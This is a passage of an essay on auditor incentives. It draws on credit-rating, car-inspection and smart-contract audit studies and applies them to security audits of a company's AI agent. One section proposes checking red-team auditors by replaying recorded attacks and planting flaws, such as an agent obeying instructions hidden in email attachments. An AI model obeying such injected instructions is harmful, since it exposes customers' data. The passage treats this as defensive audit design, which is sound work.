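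The study relies on one agency's switch, so anything else S&P changed in 1974 could have contributed to the result. Higher ratings are also not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same period and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them earlier. These agencies also tended to give their more optimistic ratings to companies that later earned higher profits. The paper's explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency access to nonpublic information.

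Both studies could be partly right, because payment by the issuer might give an agency better information while tempting it to be generous in doubtful cases. A similar trade-off probably exists in audits of AI agents. Marlow can give a firm it hires source code, logs and test accounts. A firm hired by Marlow's customers would have less reason to soften its findings but might have to attack the agent without that access. Suppose Marlow's firm finds 60% of severe flaws and reports 80% of those, while the customers' firm finds 40% and reports 95%. Marlow's firm then reports 48% of all severe flaws and the customers' firm 38%. A sponsor could avoid this trade-off by paying the auditor and requiring Marlow to provide full access.

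The people who read an audit may not want an accurate one either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations require some investors to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them buy a risky, high-yielding bond while holding less capital against it. A company that has already decided to use Marlow's agent might similarly prefer a lenient audit if its managers need the report mainly to satisfy their own compliance department.

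### Drivers who choose their inspector

Marlow can pick its auditor from many competing firms, and studies of car inspections suggest that this choice matters separately from who pays. In New York State, private garages and dealers test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price of the test, so a garage can't compete by charging less, but it can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. A garage earns $11 to $27 from each test, while a regular customer can bring in thousands of dollars' worth of repairs.

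*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points, after adjustment for the neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival turned roughly one failure in a hundred into a pass.

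Garages cluster in busy districts, which might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where competition should have no effect. Facilities that tested only their own vehicles, such as those of police departments and electricity companies, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. Competition also had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. It had a larger effect on cars built before 2001, for which the rules made it easier to hide a fault by erasing stored error codes shortly before the test.

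New facilities were especially likely to become more lenient when they faced competition. They had few regular customers, and they couldn't offer an introductory discount because the price was fixed. Many sellers of agent audits are also new to the work, though they can cut their prices.

Adding one more rival made little difference in New York, but it made car inspections more lenient in Chile. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each local market. When a new competitor entered, the share of older cars that passed at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For emissions tests alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected half as many polluting cars. The effect was largest where a monopoly gained its first rival. Pass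 rates began to rise at least six months before the rival opened, perhaps because stations wanted to become known for easy passes.

Most New York garages already had competitors that drivers could reach, which may be why adding another changed so little. Barahona and colleagues tested this explanation by applying the New York study's method to Santiago, where several companies compete. They found almost no effect, although other evidence showed that stations there were passing cars improperly.

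The market for security audits probably resembles Santiago more than a town with one inspection station, so slightly reducing the number of auditors would do little. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area a single inspection company or, failing that, assigning drivers to stations and making them pay to switch. A monopoly would be a poor choice for agent audits because testers with different skills find different flaws. Assigning auditors to companies would preserve that variety and prevent Marlow from shopping around.

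The comparison with drivers is also limited because a driver mainly wants to pass, whereas Marlow also wants to learn about flaws before an attacker finds them. Marlow may therefore want a thorough private report and a flattering public one. If so, pressure for leniency should be stronger on certificates and customer summaries than on the confidential report its engineers use.

### How to back-check an agent audit

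The engineering colleges in Gujarat could check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again. Parts of an agent audit can be checked in a similar way. If the auditor records every attack it tried and the result, a second tester can repeat a random fifth of the attacks on the same version of the agent. Suppose the auditor recorded that an attack failed all 25 times, and the second tester sees it succeed 10 times out of 25. If the attack were equally likely to succeed for both testers, all ten successes would fall in the second set by chance only about three times in 10,000.

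This kind of check requires the second tester to have the same agent, with the same model, instructions, tools and settings. A chimney changes little in ten days, but the developer of the model Marlow rents might replace it in that time. Marlow would therefore need the developer to keep the old version available.

Repeating recorded attacks can expose invented or softened results, but it doesn't test attacks the auditor never tried. An agent audit is mostly an open-ended search, and nobody has a complete list of flaws to check it against. A sponsor could create a partial list by planting some. Duflo and colleagues describe Rahman's theoretical proposal for checking a cashier, in which the employer secretly adds $20 to the register and sees whether the cashier reports a surplus. They thought the pollution equivalent, encouraging a plant to pollute more and seeing whether the auditor noticed,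 might be impractical. Planting flaws in software is easier because the sponsor can put them in a private copy of the agent that holds only invented customer data.

Suppose a sponsor hides ten flaws in a copy of Marlow's agent, such as one that lets the agent read another customer's records and one that makes it obey instructions in email attachments. If the auditor's report lists six of them, the auditor found and reported 60%. The auditor's logs might show that it also triggered a seventh, so the omission may be a problem with its reporting rather than its search. The sponsor also knows how serious each flaw is, so it can check whether the auditor understated any.

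Ten planted flaws are too few to judge an auditor fairly. An auditor that catches 60% of such flaws on average would find four or fewer out of ten in about one audit in six, and one that catches 40% would find six or more just as often. Luck matters even more if a planted flaw is a prompt injection that works only some of the time. A sponsor that wanted to pay a bonus for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would need to combine results from many audits.

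Planted flaws also have to resemble real ones. If they are easier to find, every auditor will look better than it is. Auditors who know their pay depends on planted flaws may also learn to look for signs of recent tampering. The sponsor would need Marlow's help to build the copy but should not tell Marlow which flaws it planted, since Marlow could tell its auditor.

In a repeat audit, which requires no planted flaws, a second firm tests the same version of the agent without seeing the first report, and the sponsor compares the two lists of flaws. Suppose the first firm finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first firm found 6 of the 10 flaws on the second firm's list, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all flaws and that the agent has about 20. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

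The method assumes that the firms search independently and that all the flaws are equally hard to find. But both firms will tend to find the easy ones, especially if they use the same AI tools, so their lists will overlap too much and the method will underestimate the number of flaws. A repeat audit is also weak evidence against a particular firm, because even a careful tester misses things. Repeat audits would be better for measuring how thorough audits are across the whole market.

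Such checks can be affordable. In Gujarat, the back-checks cost about a fifth of the auditors' fees when averaged across all the plants. Repeating one in five agent audits at full price would also add about a fifth to the cost of auditing, and rerunning a sample of recorded attacks should cost much less.

Random assignment of auditors would need more adjustment to work for AI agents. Measuring pollution is a standard skill, but an auditor who is good at testing coding agents may know little about a sales agent that reads email, so a sponsor would have to choose randomly from a pool of suitable firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn about the client, as they probably would with complicated agents.

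Under the Gujarat design, plants also did not control the audit's scope. Regulations fixed which pollutants the auditors had to measure, so a plant couldn't ask them to ignore its worst one. Some laws and proposals adopt parts of the design, but if Marlow could still set the scope, Marlow could leave out the calendar tool, and even an honest, randomly assigned auditor would not test it.

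## Studies of the smart contract audit market

Smart contract auditing developed without the controls that economists tested in Gujarat. Clients choose and pay their own auditors, no second inspector repeats the work, and anyone can sell an audit without a licence. The number of firms selling audits grew from a handful in 2020 to more than a hundred by August 2025, according to *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2023, revised October 2025).

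Smart contract audit firms have never settled on a common standard. *Do We Agree on What an "Audit" Is?* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson, 2026) compared 160 reports from 26 leading firms and found that the audits differed widely in how they defined scope, labelled severity and checked repairs. An investor therefore can't assume that "high severity" means the same thing in two reports.

Contests entered the market in early 2021, when the platform Code4rena began running them. Another platform, Immunefi, hosts standing bounties for protocols already in operation. Landsman and colleagues classify contests and bounties as "decentralized" auditing. Hired firms did over 91% of the audits before a protocol's launch, while bounty hunters and contestants did 77% of those after it. The later reviews matter because developers keep changing a protocol, so the pre-launch report gradually becomes outdated.

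### Audited protocols suffer more breaches

Landsman and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 audit reports and over 300 breaches and linked them to thousands of DeFi protocols. Their main sample contains 4,108 protocols that launched between January 2020 and January 2025. Of these, 46% hired an audit firm before launch, and about 4% suffered a breach within six months after launch. Breaches caused an average loss of more than $20 million, and nearly 80% of them came in the first six months after launch.

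In these records, audited protocols had about 36% higher odds of a breach than unaudited ones, after adjustment for features such as size and type of service. If 3.5% of unaudited protocols suffered a breach, for example, about 4.7% of comparable audited ones would. For clients of the largest audit firms, the odds were about 45% higher than for unaudited protocols. These differences alone do not show that audits do harm.

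Landsman and colleagues attribute this to selection bias, and the audited protocols did have riskier designs. About 25% of them relied on an oracle, a service that feeds outside data such as market prices into a smart contract, compared with 11.5% of unaudited ones. An attacker who can distort the price feed may be able to make a lending protocol pay out too much. Audited protocols were also about twice as likely to run on several blockchains, and attackers have exploited the links between blockchains in some of the largest thefts.

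### Correcting for who buys an audit

Unlike the researchers in Gujarat, who assigned auditors at random, Landsman and colleagues had to rely on statistical substitutes, and they tried several. In the table below, a positive estimate means more breaches and a negative one fewer. The standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is, and chance can easily explain an estimate less than two standard errors from zero. The rows use different scales, so only the signs of the estimates can be compared between them.

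| Effect of | Correction for selection | Protocols | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any audit | None beyond the usual controls | 3,721 | 0.304 | 0.157 |
| Any audit | Matching | 2,356 | 0.145 | 0.173 |
| Any audit | FBI warning | 4,108 | 0.382 | 1.582 |
| Top-tier auditor | Heckman correction | 1,849 | 0.173 | 0.254 |
| Top-tier auditor | Release of ChatGPT | 1,627 | −1.710 | 0.323 |
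| Top-tier auditor | Mix of blockchains | 192 | −1.541 | 0.307 |

The researchers formed 1,425 matched pairs, each with an audited protocol and an unaudited one as similar as possible in features such as deposits, funding and the number of blockchains. After matching, oracles were about equally common in both groups, at 17% and 18%. The apparent harm from audits shrank by half, and what remained could easily be due to chance.

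Audits may still be useful. The matched estimate is compatible with anything from 18% lower odds of a breach to 62% higher, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Matching also balances only what researchers can observe. Two lending protocols may have the same deposits and number of Twitter followers even though only one team tests its code carefully.

An instrumental variable is meant to deal with such hidden differences. It is an outside event that makes some projects more likely to get an audit but does not otherwise affect their risk of a breach, so it works roughly like a lottery. In August 2022, the FBI warned that criminals were increasingly exploiting DeFi and told investors to check whether a protocol had an independent code audit. Landsman and colleagues expected the strongest response from protocols whose token holders vote on major decisions, because those voters are investors.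 After the warning, new protocols of this kind became about 11 percentage points more likely to have an audit. If audits prevented breaches, these protocols should also have become safer.

The instrument was too weak to determine the effect. Economists often want an instrument to have an F-statistic, a standard measure of its strength, of at least 10, and the published figures imply about 6. The resulting estimate has a standard error four times its own size, so it is compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect.

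Buying an audit, regardless of who performs it, has not measurably reduced breaches. This is unsurprising because audits range from a cheap scan to a month of expert work, and because a protocol can lose money in ways that a review of its contracts would never catch. BadgerDAO, for example, lost about $120 million after attackers tampered with its website. Marlow's customers should expect a similarly weak link between whether an agent has been audited and how safe it is, although no comparable data on agents exist to test this.

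### Do prominent auditors do better?

Landsman and colleagues report better results for "top-tier" auditors. They classed an auditor as top-tier if it ranked among the three largest by share of newly launched protocols over the previous six months. The firms that qualified at some point were CertiK, PeckShield, Hacken, Halborn, Quantstamp and SlowMist.

This measures popularity. A firm could reach the top three by advertising heavily or by working fast, and a small firm that did a few very thorough audits would fall into the bottom tier. Trail of Bits, which audited OpenClaw, has also reviewed DeFi protocols but isn't one of the six, so its audits would count as bottom-tier.

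The evidence that these auditors prevent breaches depends on the method. Landsman and colleagues found no detectable difference between top-tier auditors and the rest when they used a Heckman correction. This correction first estimates, from a protocol's visible features, how likely the protocol was to buy an audit. It then compares the clients of different auditors, adjusting for protocols that bought an audit although their features made this unlikely. Such a protocol may have had a reason that isn't in the data, such as a weakness its developers already knew about.

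The favourable estimates come from two instrumental variables. One is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave developers a cheap way to check their own code. Teams with a public GitHub repository were best placed to use it, and they became 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier auditor after the release. Breaches then rose among these teams relative to others, and Landsman and colleagues attribute the increase to the audits the teams had given up.

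But the release of ChatGPT could have affected breaches more directly. Developers may have used it to write more code in less time, with more mistakes, and attackers may have used it to search for flaws in the code these teams had published. Either effect would make the missing audits look more important than they were. The bias could also run the other way, because AI may have made some teams' code safer and so hidden part of the harm from losing a top-tier auditor. In the researchers' test, the older model GPT-3.5 caught 62.5% of the known flaws in a set of sample contracts. The data don't show which effect was larger.

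The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. Taken literally, it implies that hiring a top-tier auditor would cut a 4% risk of a breach to about 0.03%. That is an implausibly large effect for a code review, especially since the same firms' clients suffered more breaches than average before the correction. The result for losses is weaker still. Landsman and colleagues describe the reduction as significant, but in the main sample its standard error is almost as large as the estimate.

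The other instrument relies on differences between blockchains. On some, many protocols let token holders vote on decisions, and Landsman and colleagues argue that scrutiny from these voters makes an expensive auditor less necessary. Protocols that did more of their business on such blockchains were less likely to hire a top-tier auditor. The estimate again shows far fewer breaches for protocols that hired one. But it rests on only 192 protocols, of which about eight would have suffered a breach at the overall rate of 4%. Blockchains also differ in their fees, their technology and the projects they attract, and any of these could affect how often thieves succeed.

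The researchers may have become more cautious since the October 2025 draft. An online abstract under the paper's original title, *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols* (Lyandres, 2024), appears to have been updated after that draft. It calls the evidence "descriptive" and repeats that having an audit at launch makes no significant difference to breaches, but it no longer mentions fewer breaches among clients of top-tier auditors or protocols with bounties.

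### Do bounties prevent breaches?

Landsman and colleagues studied bounties by following protocols month by month after launch. The chance of a breach was 0.4 percentage points lower for protocols with a bounty than for similar protocols without one. When they compared each protocol before and after it adopted a bounty, the chance was 1.7 points lower afterward. Unlike the estimates for audit firms, these show a benefit even before correction for selection.

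Timing could explain much of the lower breach rate in months when a protocol has a bounty. Most breaches happen in a protocol's first six months, and many protocols open a bounty later, often because they have just suffered a breach. Landsman and colleagues estimate that a breach raises the chance of adopting a bounty within six months by 15 to 20 percentage points, from about 10%. Months with a bounty would therefore tend to have fewer breaches even if no bounty hunter ever found a flaw. The study's listed controls include the calendar year but not the protocol's age.

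The study also uses ChatGPT's release as an instrument for bounties, since teams with public code became slightly more likely to adopt one afterwards. It estimates that bounties reduce the chance of a breach by 28 percentage points. This can't be right as a general figure, because only about 4% of protocols suffer a breach in their first six months and a probability can't fall below zero. And if ChatGPT's release changed both which auditors teams hired and whether they offered bounties, it can't be used to tell which change affected breaches.

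Bounties may well help, since they keep people looking for flaws after the hired firm has left and the code has changed. But the study can't be used to estimate how much they help, or to separate the effect of standing bounties from that of contests, which differ a good deal in who takes part and for how long.

### What a breach costs the auditor

Smart contracts also offer a rare chance to measure R, the auditor's loss when a client suffers a breach, which appears in the earlier condition for honest reporting. Landsman and colleagues tracked the market shares of the six top-tier firms. A firm lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months of a breach at a protocol it had audited. The firms' average share was 20%, so they lost about a fifth of their business.

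The loss was no longer clear at six months, when the estimate was a gain of 1.6 points, or at twelve months, when it was a loss of 1.6 points. Chance could explain either result. The twelve-month estimate is too imprecise to rule out a lasting loss as large as the first one. All of these estimates are less certain than they look because they come from only six firms.

Nearly 10,000 reports in five years is about 165 a month, and 4.2% of that is about seven audits a month. If the loss lasted three months, the firm would miss about 21 audits. At $15,000 to $100,000 each, the range Zealynx gave for a serious audit, the firm would lose roughly $300,000 to $2 million in revenue. The $1 million assumed for a scandal in the earlier example falls within that estimate. The penalty is still small next to the average breach, which costs a protocol and its users more than $20 million.

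Public communication after a hack seems to affect how well an auditor recovers. In August 2021, a thief took over $600 million from Poly Network, which moves assets between blockchains, and later returned most of it. CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken had all audited Poly Network before its launch. CertiK published a detailed technical explanation of the attack within 48 hours, and its market share fell from roughly 35% to 25% and then recovered. PeckShield tracked the stolen funds live on Twitter and regained some of its lost share. Hacken mostly reassured clients in private, and its share dropped from 15–20% to below 5%. One event can't prove that communication made the difference. If it did, an auditor that missed a flaw could limit the damage to its business by explaining the theft well, which is much cheaper than finding the flaw beforehand.

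Large thefts also bring prominent auditors new clients. After six of the biggest breaches, new protocols that used oracles became 5.1 percentage points more likely to hire a top-tier auditor and 5.0 points less likely to hire another firm. Among larger protocols with no earlier audit, suffering a breach multiplied the odds of hiring a top-tier auditor by almost five, with no such increase for other auditors. Leading firms may therefore gain business from breaches at other firms' clients, although they lose business when their own clients are breached.

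In *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace*, Knechel, Maex and Park studied 28 breaches of at least $1 million between 2020 and mid-2022 to see what happened to the auditors' other clients. In the week or so after a breach, protocols that the same auditor had recently reviewed lost roughly 4% to 9% of their deposits, depending on the statistical method. That was about 3 to 6 percentage points worse than for recent clients of other auditors. Twitter users also mentioned the auditor more often, though the auditor posted no more than usual.

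This fits Arruñada's argument that a scandal devalues the audits of an auditor's honest clients, but the effect on those clients' token prices was too small to distinguish from chance. Some depositors may also have left because the protocols' similar designs exposed them to the same technical risk, rather than because of the auditor's name.

Outsiders can rarely trace an AI agent's failure to its auditor. The smart contract figures are therefore better read as an upper estimate of the penalty auditors face when an agent they audited fails, at least while audits and incidents stay private.

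### Why an audit can pay for itself

Depositors reward protocols for having an audit. *Auditing decentralized finance* (Bhambhwani and Huang, 2023) examined 316 of the largest protocols. Deposits rose significantly after a protocol's first audit, as did the value of its token (a tradable asset the protocol issues, somewhat like a share), especially if the auditor had a reputation for quality. Protocols with more and better auditors also lost less when the stablecoin TerraUSD, a token meant to hold its value at one dollar, collapsed and helped to wipe out almost 65% of all DeFi deposits. The collapse had nothing to do with flaws in these protocols' code, so the audits probably reassured investors, or else stronger protocols had bought more audits.

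*Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Assurance* (Bourveau, Brendel and Schoenfeld, 2023) measured token prices around the release of audit reports. Prices rose by 2.8% to 4.6%, or by 2.2% to 3.4% after adjustment. Only the largest projects have usable price data, so the result may not hold for small ones.

A 3% rise is enough to cover the cost of most audits. A project whose tokens are worth $10 million would gain $300,000, several times the price of an ordinary audit. Even a $100,000 audit would break even at a token value of about $3.3 million. Founders usually hold some of the tokens, so part of the gain goes to the people who decide whether to buy the audit.

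Projects often commission audits around a launch or a major upgrade, so other good news might explain some of the increase. Knechel and colleagues found that token prices were about 19% higher in the three months after an audit than the same protocol's prices would otherwise have been, but showed no clear rise in the three months before. That makes it less likely that projects simply buy audits when they are already doing well. It doesn't rule out that an announcement made at the same time as the audit raised prices.

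None of these price studies shows that the audited code became safer. Investors may be right to expect fewer thefts, or they may be responding only to the fact that an audit took place. Landsman and colleagues found no benefit from audits in general, which suggests that investors reward at least some audits that prevent very little.

Knechel and colleagues looked at what investors reward in an auditor. They split audits by how much attention the auditor received on Twitter, which they treat as a sign of advertising, and by the length of the audit report, which they treat as a sign of quality. These are the associated increases in token price, converted to percentages:

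| Type of audit | Increase in token price |
|---|---|
| Auditor with many Twitter mentions | 30% |
| Auditor with few Twitter mentions | 4% |
| Long report | 29% |
| Short report | 11% |

Both differences are statistically significant, and Knechel and colleagues find that an audit is worth most when heavy advertising and high quality go together. Their other measures gave weaker results. Neither the auditor's own number of posts nor the number of items the report listed as examined made a clear difference. Mentions by other people are a crude measure of advertising, since good work can also attract them, and page length is a crude measure of quality because an auditor can pad a report.

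Still, investors in this market can at least open the report and see how long it is, while Marlow's customers would normally see only a certificate or the auditor's name. A thorough audit would then win Marlow no more sales than a shallow one from an equally famous firm. Suppose a corporate customer requires an outside audit before signing a contract that would earn Marlow $100,000 in profit. A $40,000 audit pays for itself as soon as the customer signs, however many flaws the testers find. Marlow gains more from a deeper search if it prevents an attack, but that gain is uncertain and may come years later. The contract is worth the same even with the cheapest audit the customer will accept.

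## Thefts compared with audit reports

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares the flaws that smart contract auditors report with those that thieves use. It covers 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 audit firms and 218 thefts worth $7.76 billion, with both sets running from January 2022 to March 2026. The thefts include attacks on exchanges, which hold customers' money themselves, as well as on DeFi protocols. Beyer works for Oak Security, which sells smart contract audits.

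### What auditors report and what thieves take

About half the losses had causes that hardly appear in audit reports. Stolen private keys, the secret codes that authorise payments, accounted for 24.4% of losses, and deception such as phishing for another 19.5%. Breaches at suppliers and abuse of protocols' voting rules bring the total to 49.6%. Beyer calls all of these "human-vector" attacks. Logic errors, poor code quality and weak checks on inputs made up 37.6% of audit findings but only 3.8% of losses.

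In the table below, the shares of thefts are calculated from Beyer's counts.

| Cause | Share of audit findings | Share of thefts | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | Negligible | 21% | 24.4% |
| Phishing and other deception | Negligible | 6% | 19.5% |
| Access control (who may do what) | 9.8% | 14% | 12.8% |
| Price manipulation | 4.3% | 20% | 8.6% |
| Logic errors | 14.6% | 17% | 3.8% |

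The mismatch for logic errors nearly disappears when one counts thefts instead of dollars. Logic errors caused 17% of thefts and made up 14.6% of audit findings, but the average logic-error theft took $8 million, compared with $126 million for deception. A few huge thefts dominate the dollar figures. The largest took $1.43 billion from the exchange Bybit, where attackers tricked staff into approving a disguised transaction. Without it, the human-vector share of losses falls from 49.6% to 38%.

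The theft of $624 million from the Ronin Network in 2022 has the opposite effect. Beyer describes it as a theft of keys, but it can't be in the human-vector total, which is only $502 million for 2022. Counting it there would raise the human-vector share to about 58%. Only access control and price manipulation are large enough to contain it. If Beyer counted it under access control, as seems likely, the category's other losses total only about $370 million. That would weaken Beyer's argument that access control is where code review findings and real attacks overlap.

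The comparison also depends on how each source classifies thefts. Beyer lists no significant losses from weak input checks, while the audit firm Halborn blames them for 34.6% of direct attacks on contract code. Beyer may have counted some of the same thefts as logic errors.

The share of losses due to stolen keys also depends on which victims are counted. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* attributes just 8.1% of DeFi protocols' losses in 2025 to stolen keys, because the largest stolen-key losses that year were at exchanges. In the first half of 2026, CertiK counted 204 incidents that exploited code flaws, more than for any other cause, but they accounted for only about 12% of the money lost.

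The comparison can't show whether code audits work. If auditors found every logic error and their clients fixed them all, audit reports would list many logic errors and no thief would use one. Most findings are also too minor to interest a thief, since auditors rated about 60% of them as low severity or informational. Beyer acknowledges that the findings and the thefts describe different populations. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that code audits leave out keys, staff and suppliers, and that attacks on these can be very expensive.

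That conclusion also suits an audit firm, since it attributes many thefts to things that clients didn't pay auditors to examine and recommends that clients also buy other kinds of review. Some of Beyer's supporting claims are too generous to auditors. Of the 12 largest thefts from audited protocols, Beyer places nine outside the usual scope of an audit and names three that exploited code flaws. But a fourth theft on the list, of $80 million from FEI/Rari, exploited reentrancy, a well-known coding flaw that lets an attacker call a function again before it has finished, so at most eight were outside the usual scope.

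In Beyer's paper, the share of findings rated critical or high fell from 22.7% in 2022 to 16.8% in 2023 and 15.0% by 2025. Beyer also says that the share stayed between 15% and 17% in every complete year, which the 2022 figure contradicts. Code may have improved, or auditors may have become more lenient. The mix of firms also changed, with 12 publishing reports in 2022 and 17 in 2024, and firms don't agree on what counts as severe.

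### Whether the report named the flaw

In *DeFi Auditing*, Feng, Hitsch and colleagues took 43 audited projects that were attacked between April 2018 and April 2022 and compared each theft with the victim's own audit report.

| What the audit report said about the exploited flaw | Projects |
|---|---|
| Named it | 7 |
| Auditors looked for this type of flaw but didn't find it | 11 |
| Didn't mention it | 25 |

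Of the seven projects whose reports named the flaw, two had fixed it, one had partly fixed it, three had done nothing, and the outcome for the seventh is unclear. So in at least four cases, the client left some or all of a reported flaw in place. A more honest or skilful auditor would not have helped these clients' users, but a second check of the repairs might have.

The 11 failed searches suggest that the auditors lacked skill or time. Five involved missing checks in the code and three involved calls to untrusted contracts. A code review could in principle catch both. The 25 reports that don't mention the flaw are harder to interpret, because it may have been out of scope, or the auditor may have missed it or left it out. Feng and colleagues suggest either limited scope or a lack of transparency, but readers can rarely tell which from a published report.

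Auditors named the flaw in seven reports, or 16% of the total, but they may find far more than 16% of dangerous flaws. Suppose audited projects contain 100 dangerous flaws, auditors name 80 of them and clients fix 76 of those. If thieves exploit all 24 that remain, auditors will have named only four of the exploited flaws, or 17%, even though they named 80% of all the dangerous flaws.

These cases also can't be used to rank auditors. CertiK appears in 13 of the 36 cases in which the flaw was missing from the report, but it was also one of the busiest firms in the market.

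### Why the published figures clash

Articles about audits often quote the share of hacked projects that had been audited, and the figures vary widely. The best-known figure, 92%, comes from *Smart Contract Audits Have Failed* (Fang, 2023). Victor Fang runs AnChain.AI, which was promoting a security monitoring product as a better approach than spending mostly on audits. Another common figure, 10.8%, comes from Halborn, which sells audits, and measures audited projects' share of the money lost rather than their share of the victims.

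| Source | Thefts counted | Victims with an audit | Share of losses at audited victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang | Major smart contract hacks in 2022 | 92% | Not given |
| Beyer | 218 thefts, 2022 to March 2026 | 48% | 55% |
| Feng and colleagues | Attacks from April 2018 to April 2022 | About 23% | Not given |
| Halborn | The 100 largest hacks, 2014 to 2024 | 20% | 10.8% |

Fang's definition explains only part of the gap with Beyer. In 2022, Beyer counted 46 thefts, and 23 of the victims had at least one public audit. Fang considered only hacks of smart contracts, so a fair comparison would leave out Beyer's 11 human-vector attacks. Even if all 23 audited victims were among the remaining 35, their share would be 66%, far below Fang's 92%. The rest of the gap must come from which hacks Fang called major or what Fang and Beyer each accepted as an audit. Fang offers the underlying list only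 on request.

Beyer counts a victim as audited if it had any public audit before the theft, even if the audit didn't cover what failed. Bybit counts as audited because someone had audited its contract, though not the interface that staff used to approve transactions. Bybit's loss is a third of the total for audited victims. Without it, their share of all losses drops from 55% to 45%.

Halborn's list goes back to 2014, long before smart contract audits were common, which helps explain its low figures. An earlier edition, which ran to 2023, put the audited share of losses at 14.3%.

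People also misstate these numbers when they repeat them. *The Audit Paradox* (Carlos, 2026), an article on the auditor Zealynx's training site, first quotes the 10.8% correctly but then says that the other 89.2% of losses came from audited contracts, which reverses Halborn's finding. It also treats the 10.8% as evidence that unaudited protocols are riskier per dollar held. Showing that would require knowing how much money audited and unaudited protocols held, which Halborn's figure doesn't include.

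Even an accurate figure for the share of victims that had audits can't show whether audits help, because it leaves out the protocols that weren't hacked. Suppose 800 protocols have an audit and 200 don't. If thieves hack 2% of the audited protocols (16) and 5% of the unaudited ones (10), audited protocols make up 62% of the victims, even though each was 60% less likely to be hacked. If 970 of the 1,000 protocols had audits and the risks stayed the same, about 93% of victims would be audited, close to Fang's figure.

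Shares of losses are no better a measure. If the average theft in the example takes $20 million from an audited protocol and $4 million from an unaudited one, audited protocols would suffer 89% of the losses, mainly because richer protocols buy audits.

In the records that Landsman and colleagues collected, 46% of DeFi protocols hired an audit firm before launch. Of the theft victims in Beyer's data, 48% had an audit. These similar figures don't show that audited and unaudited protocols were equally likely to suffer a theft, because Beyer also counts exchanges and audits after launch. Even a proper comparison of theft rates would be subject to the selection bias that Landsman and colleagues tried to correct with regressions.

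### Euler Finance

Fang counted ten audits of Euler Finance, a lending protocol, by six firms. Euler announced when it bought $10 million of cover, a form of insurance against theft through code flaws, that the seller was Sherlock, one of those six firms. Euler also offered a bounty of up to $1 million. A thief still took about $197 million from Euler in March 2023.

The developers introduced the faulty code while fixing a smaller flaw. In 2022 a bounty hunter known as Kankodu earned $50,000 for reporting that an attacker could steal the first deposits in new markets, according to The Block's *Whitehat claims a bug fix inadvertently led to the $200M Euler attack*. To fix the problem in existing markets, the developers added a function that let users donate their deposits to Euler's reserves. The function didn't check whether donors could still cover their debts afterwards.

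The attacker borrowed a large sum for the length of one transaction and used it to build up deposits and debts on Euler. The attacker then donated enough of the deposits that the debts exceeded what was left. Euler let anyone take over such a position at a discount, as lending protocols commonly do. The attacker took it over from a second account, and the discount was worth more than the donation.

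The public accounts name only one review that covered the new function. WatchPug carried it out for Sherlock in July 2022 and missed the flaw, CryptoRank reports. Omniscia, another of Euler's auditors, said the function was outside the scope of all its audits, according to CryptoPotato. The count of ten audits is therefore a poor measure of how much scrutiny the faulty code received. WatchPug reviewed this function specifically, which also contradicts Beyer, who names Euler among the thefts where the faulty code was new since the audit, out of scope or on a path that the review didn't fully cover. The bounty didn't help either, since nobody reported the flaw in the eight months it was live.

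Rekt's *Euler Finance* reported that Sherlock took responsibility for missing the flaw and agreed to pay $4.5 million. The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023) explains that the cover had a limit of $7 million by then, and that a second limit, tied to the size of Sherlock's reserves, reduced the payment. Sherlock paid $3.3 million almost at once. Euler's later plan for repaying users lists about $4.4 million received from Sherlock, roughly 2% of the theft. Nexus Mutual, which had sold cover to Sherlock, contributed $1 million, according to its *Euler Finance Exploit*.

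Euler's users recovered their money mainly because the attacker returned most of it after three weeks of negotiation. The returned assets were worth about $240 million by then, because the price of the cryptocurrency ether had risen.

Because Sherlock provided cover, a theft through a covered flaw would automatically cost it money, whether or not the public blamed it. Most audits lack this kind of incentive. In Euler's (2024) history of the theft, a co-founder writes that the auditor was "strongly incentivised to get it right". This one failure shows that a financial stake doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find a flaw, though cover may still make auditors more careful on average.

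Sherlock's stake was also smaller than it looked, because outside investors supplied much of the money in the pool that paid claims. They earned a yield of around 19% a year and could lose up to half their deposit in a single claim. DL News' *DeFi insurer Sherlock teeters on the edge after reserves fall 90%* reports that protocols paid 3% of the covered amount each year. At that rate, it takes about 33 years of premiums from a protocol to pay for one full claim on it. After the Euler payment, the pool held $2.9 million against $16.5 million of cover for other protocols. Sherlock raised its premiums, and its co-founder admitted that thefts were more frequent than the company had expected.

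An auditor could sell Marlow similar cover, but the two would first have to agree on what a leaked customer list is worth, and they would need logs to prove which version of the agent leaked it. The cover would strengthen the auditor's incentive only if the auditor paid a good part of each claim itself instead of passing it all on to investors.

### What AI does to the price of an audit

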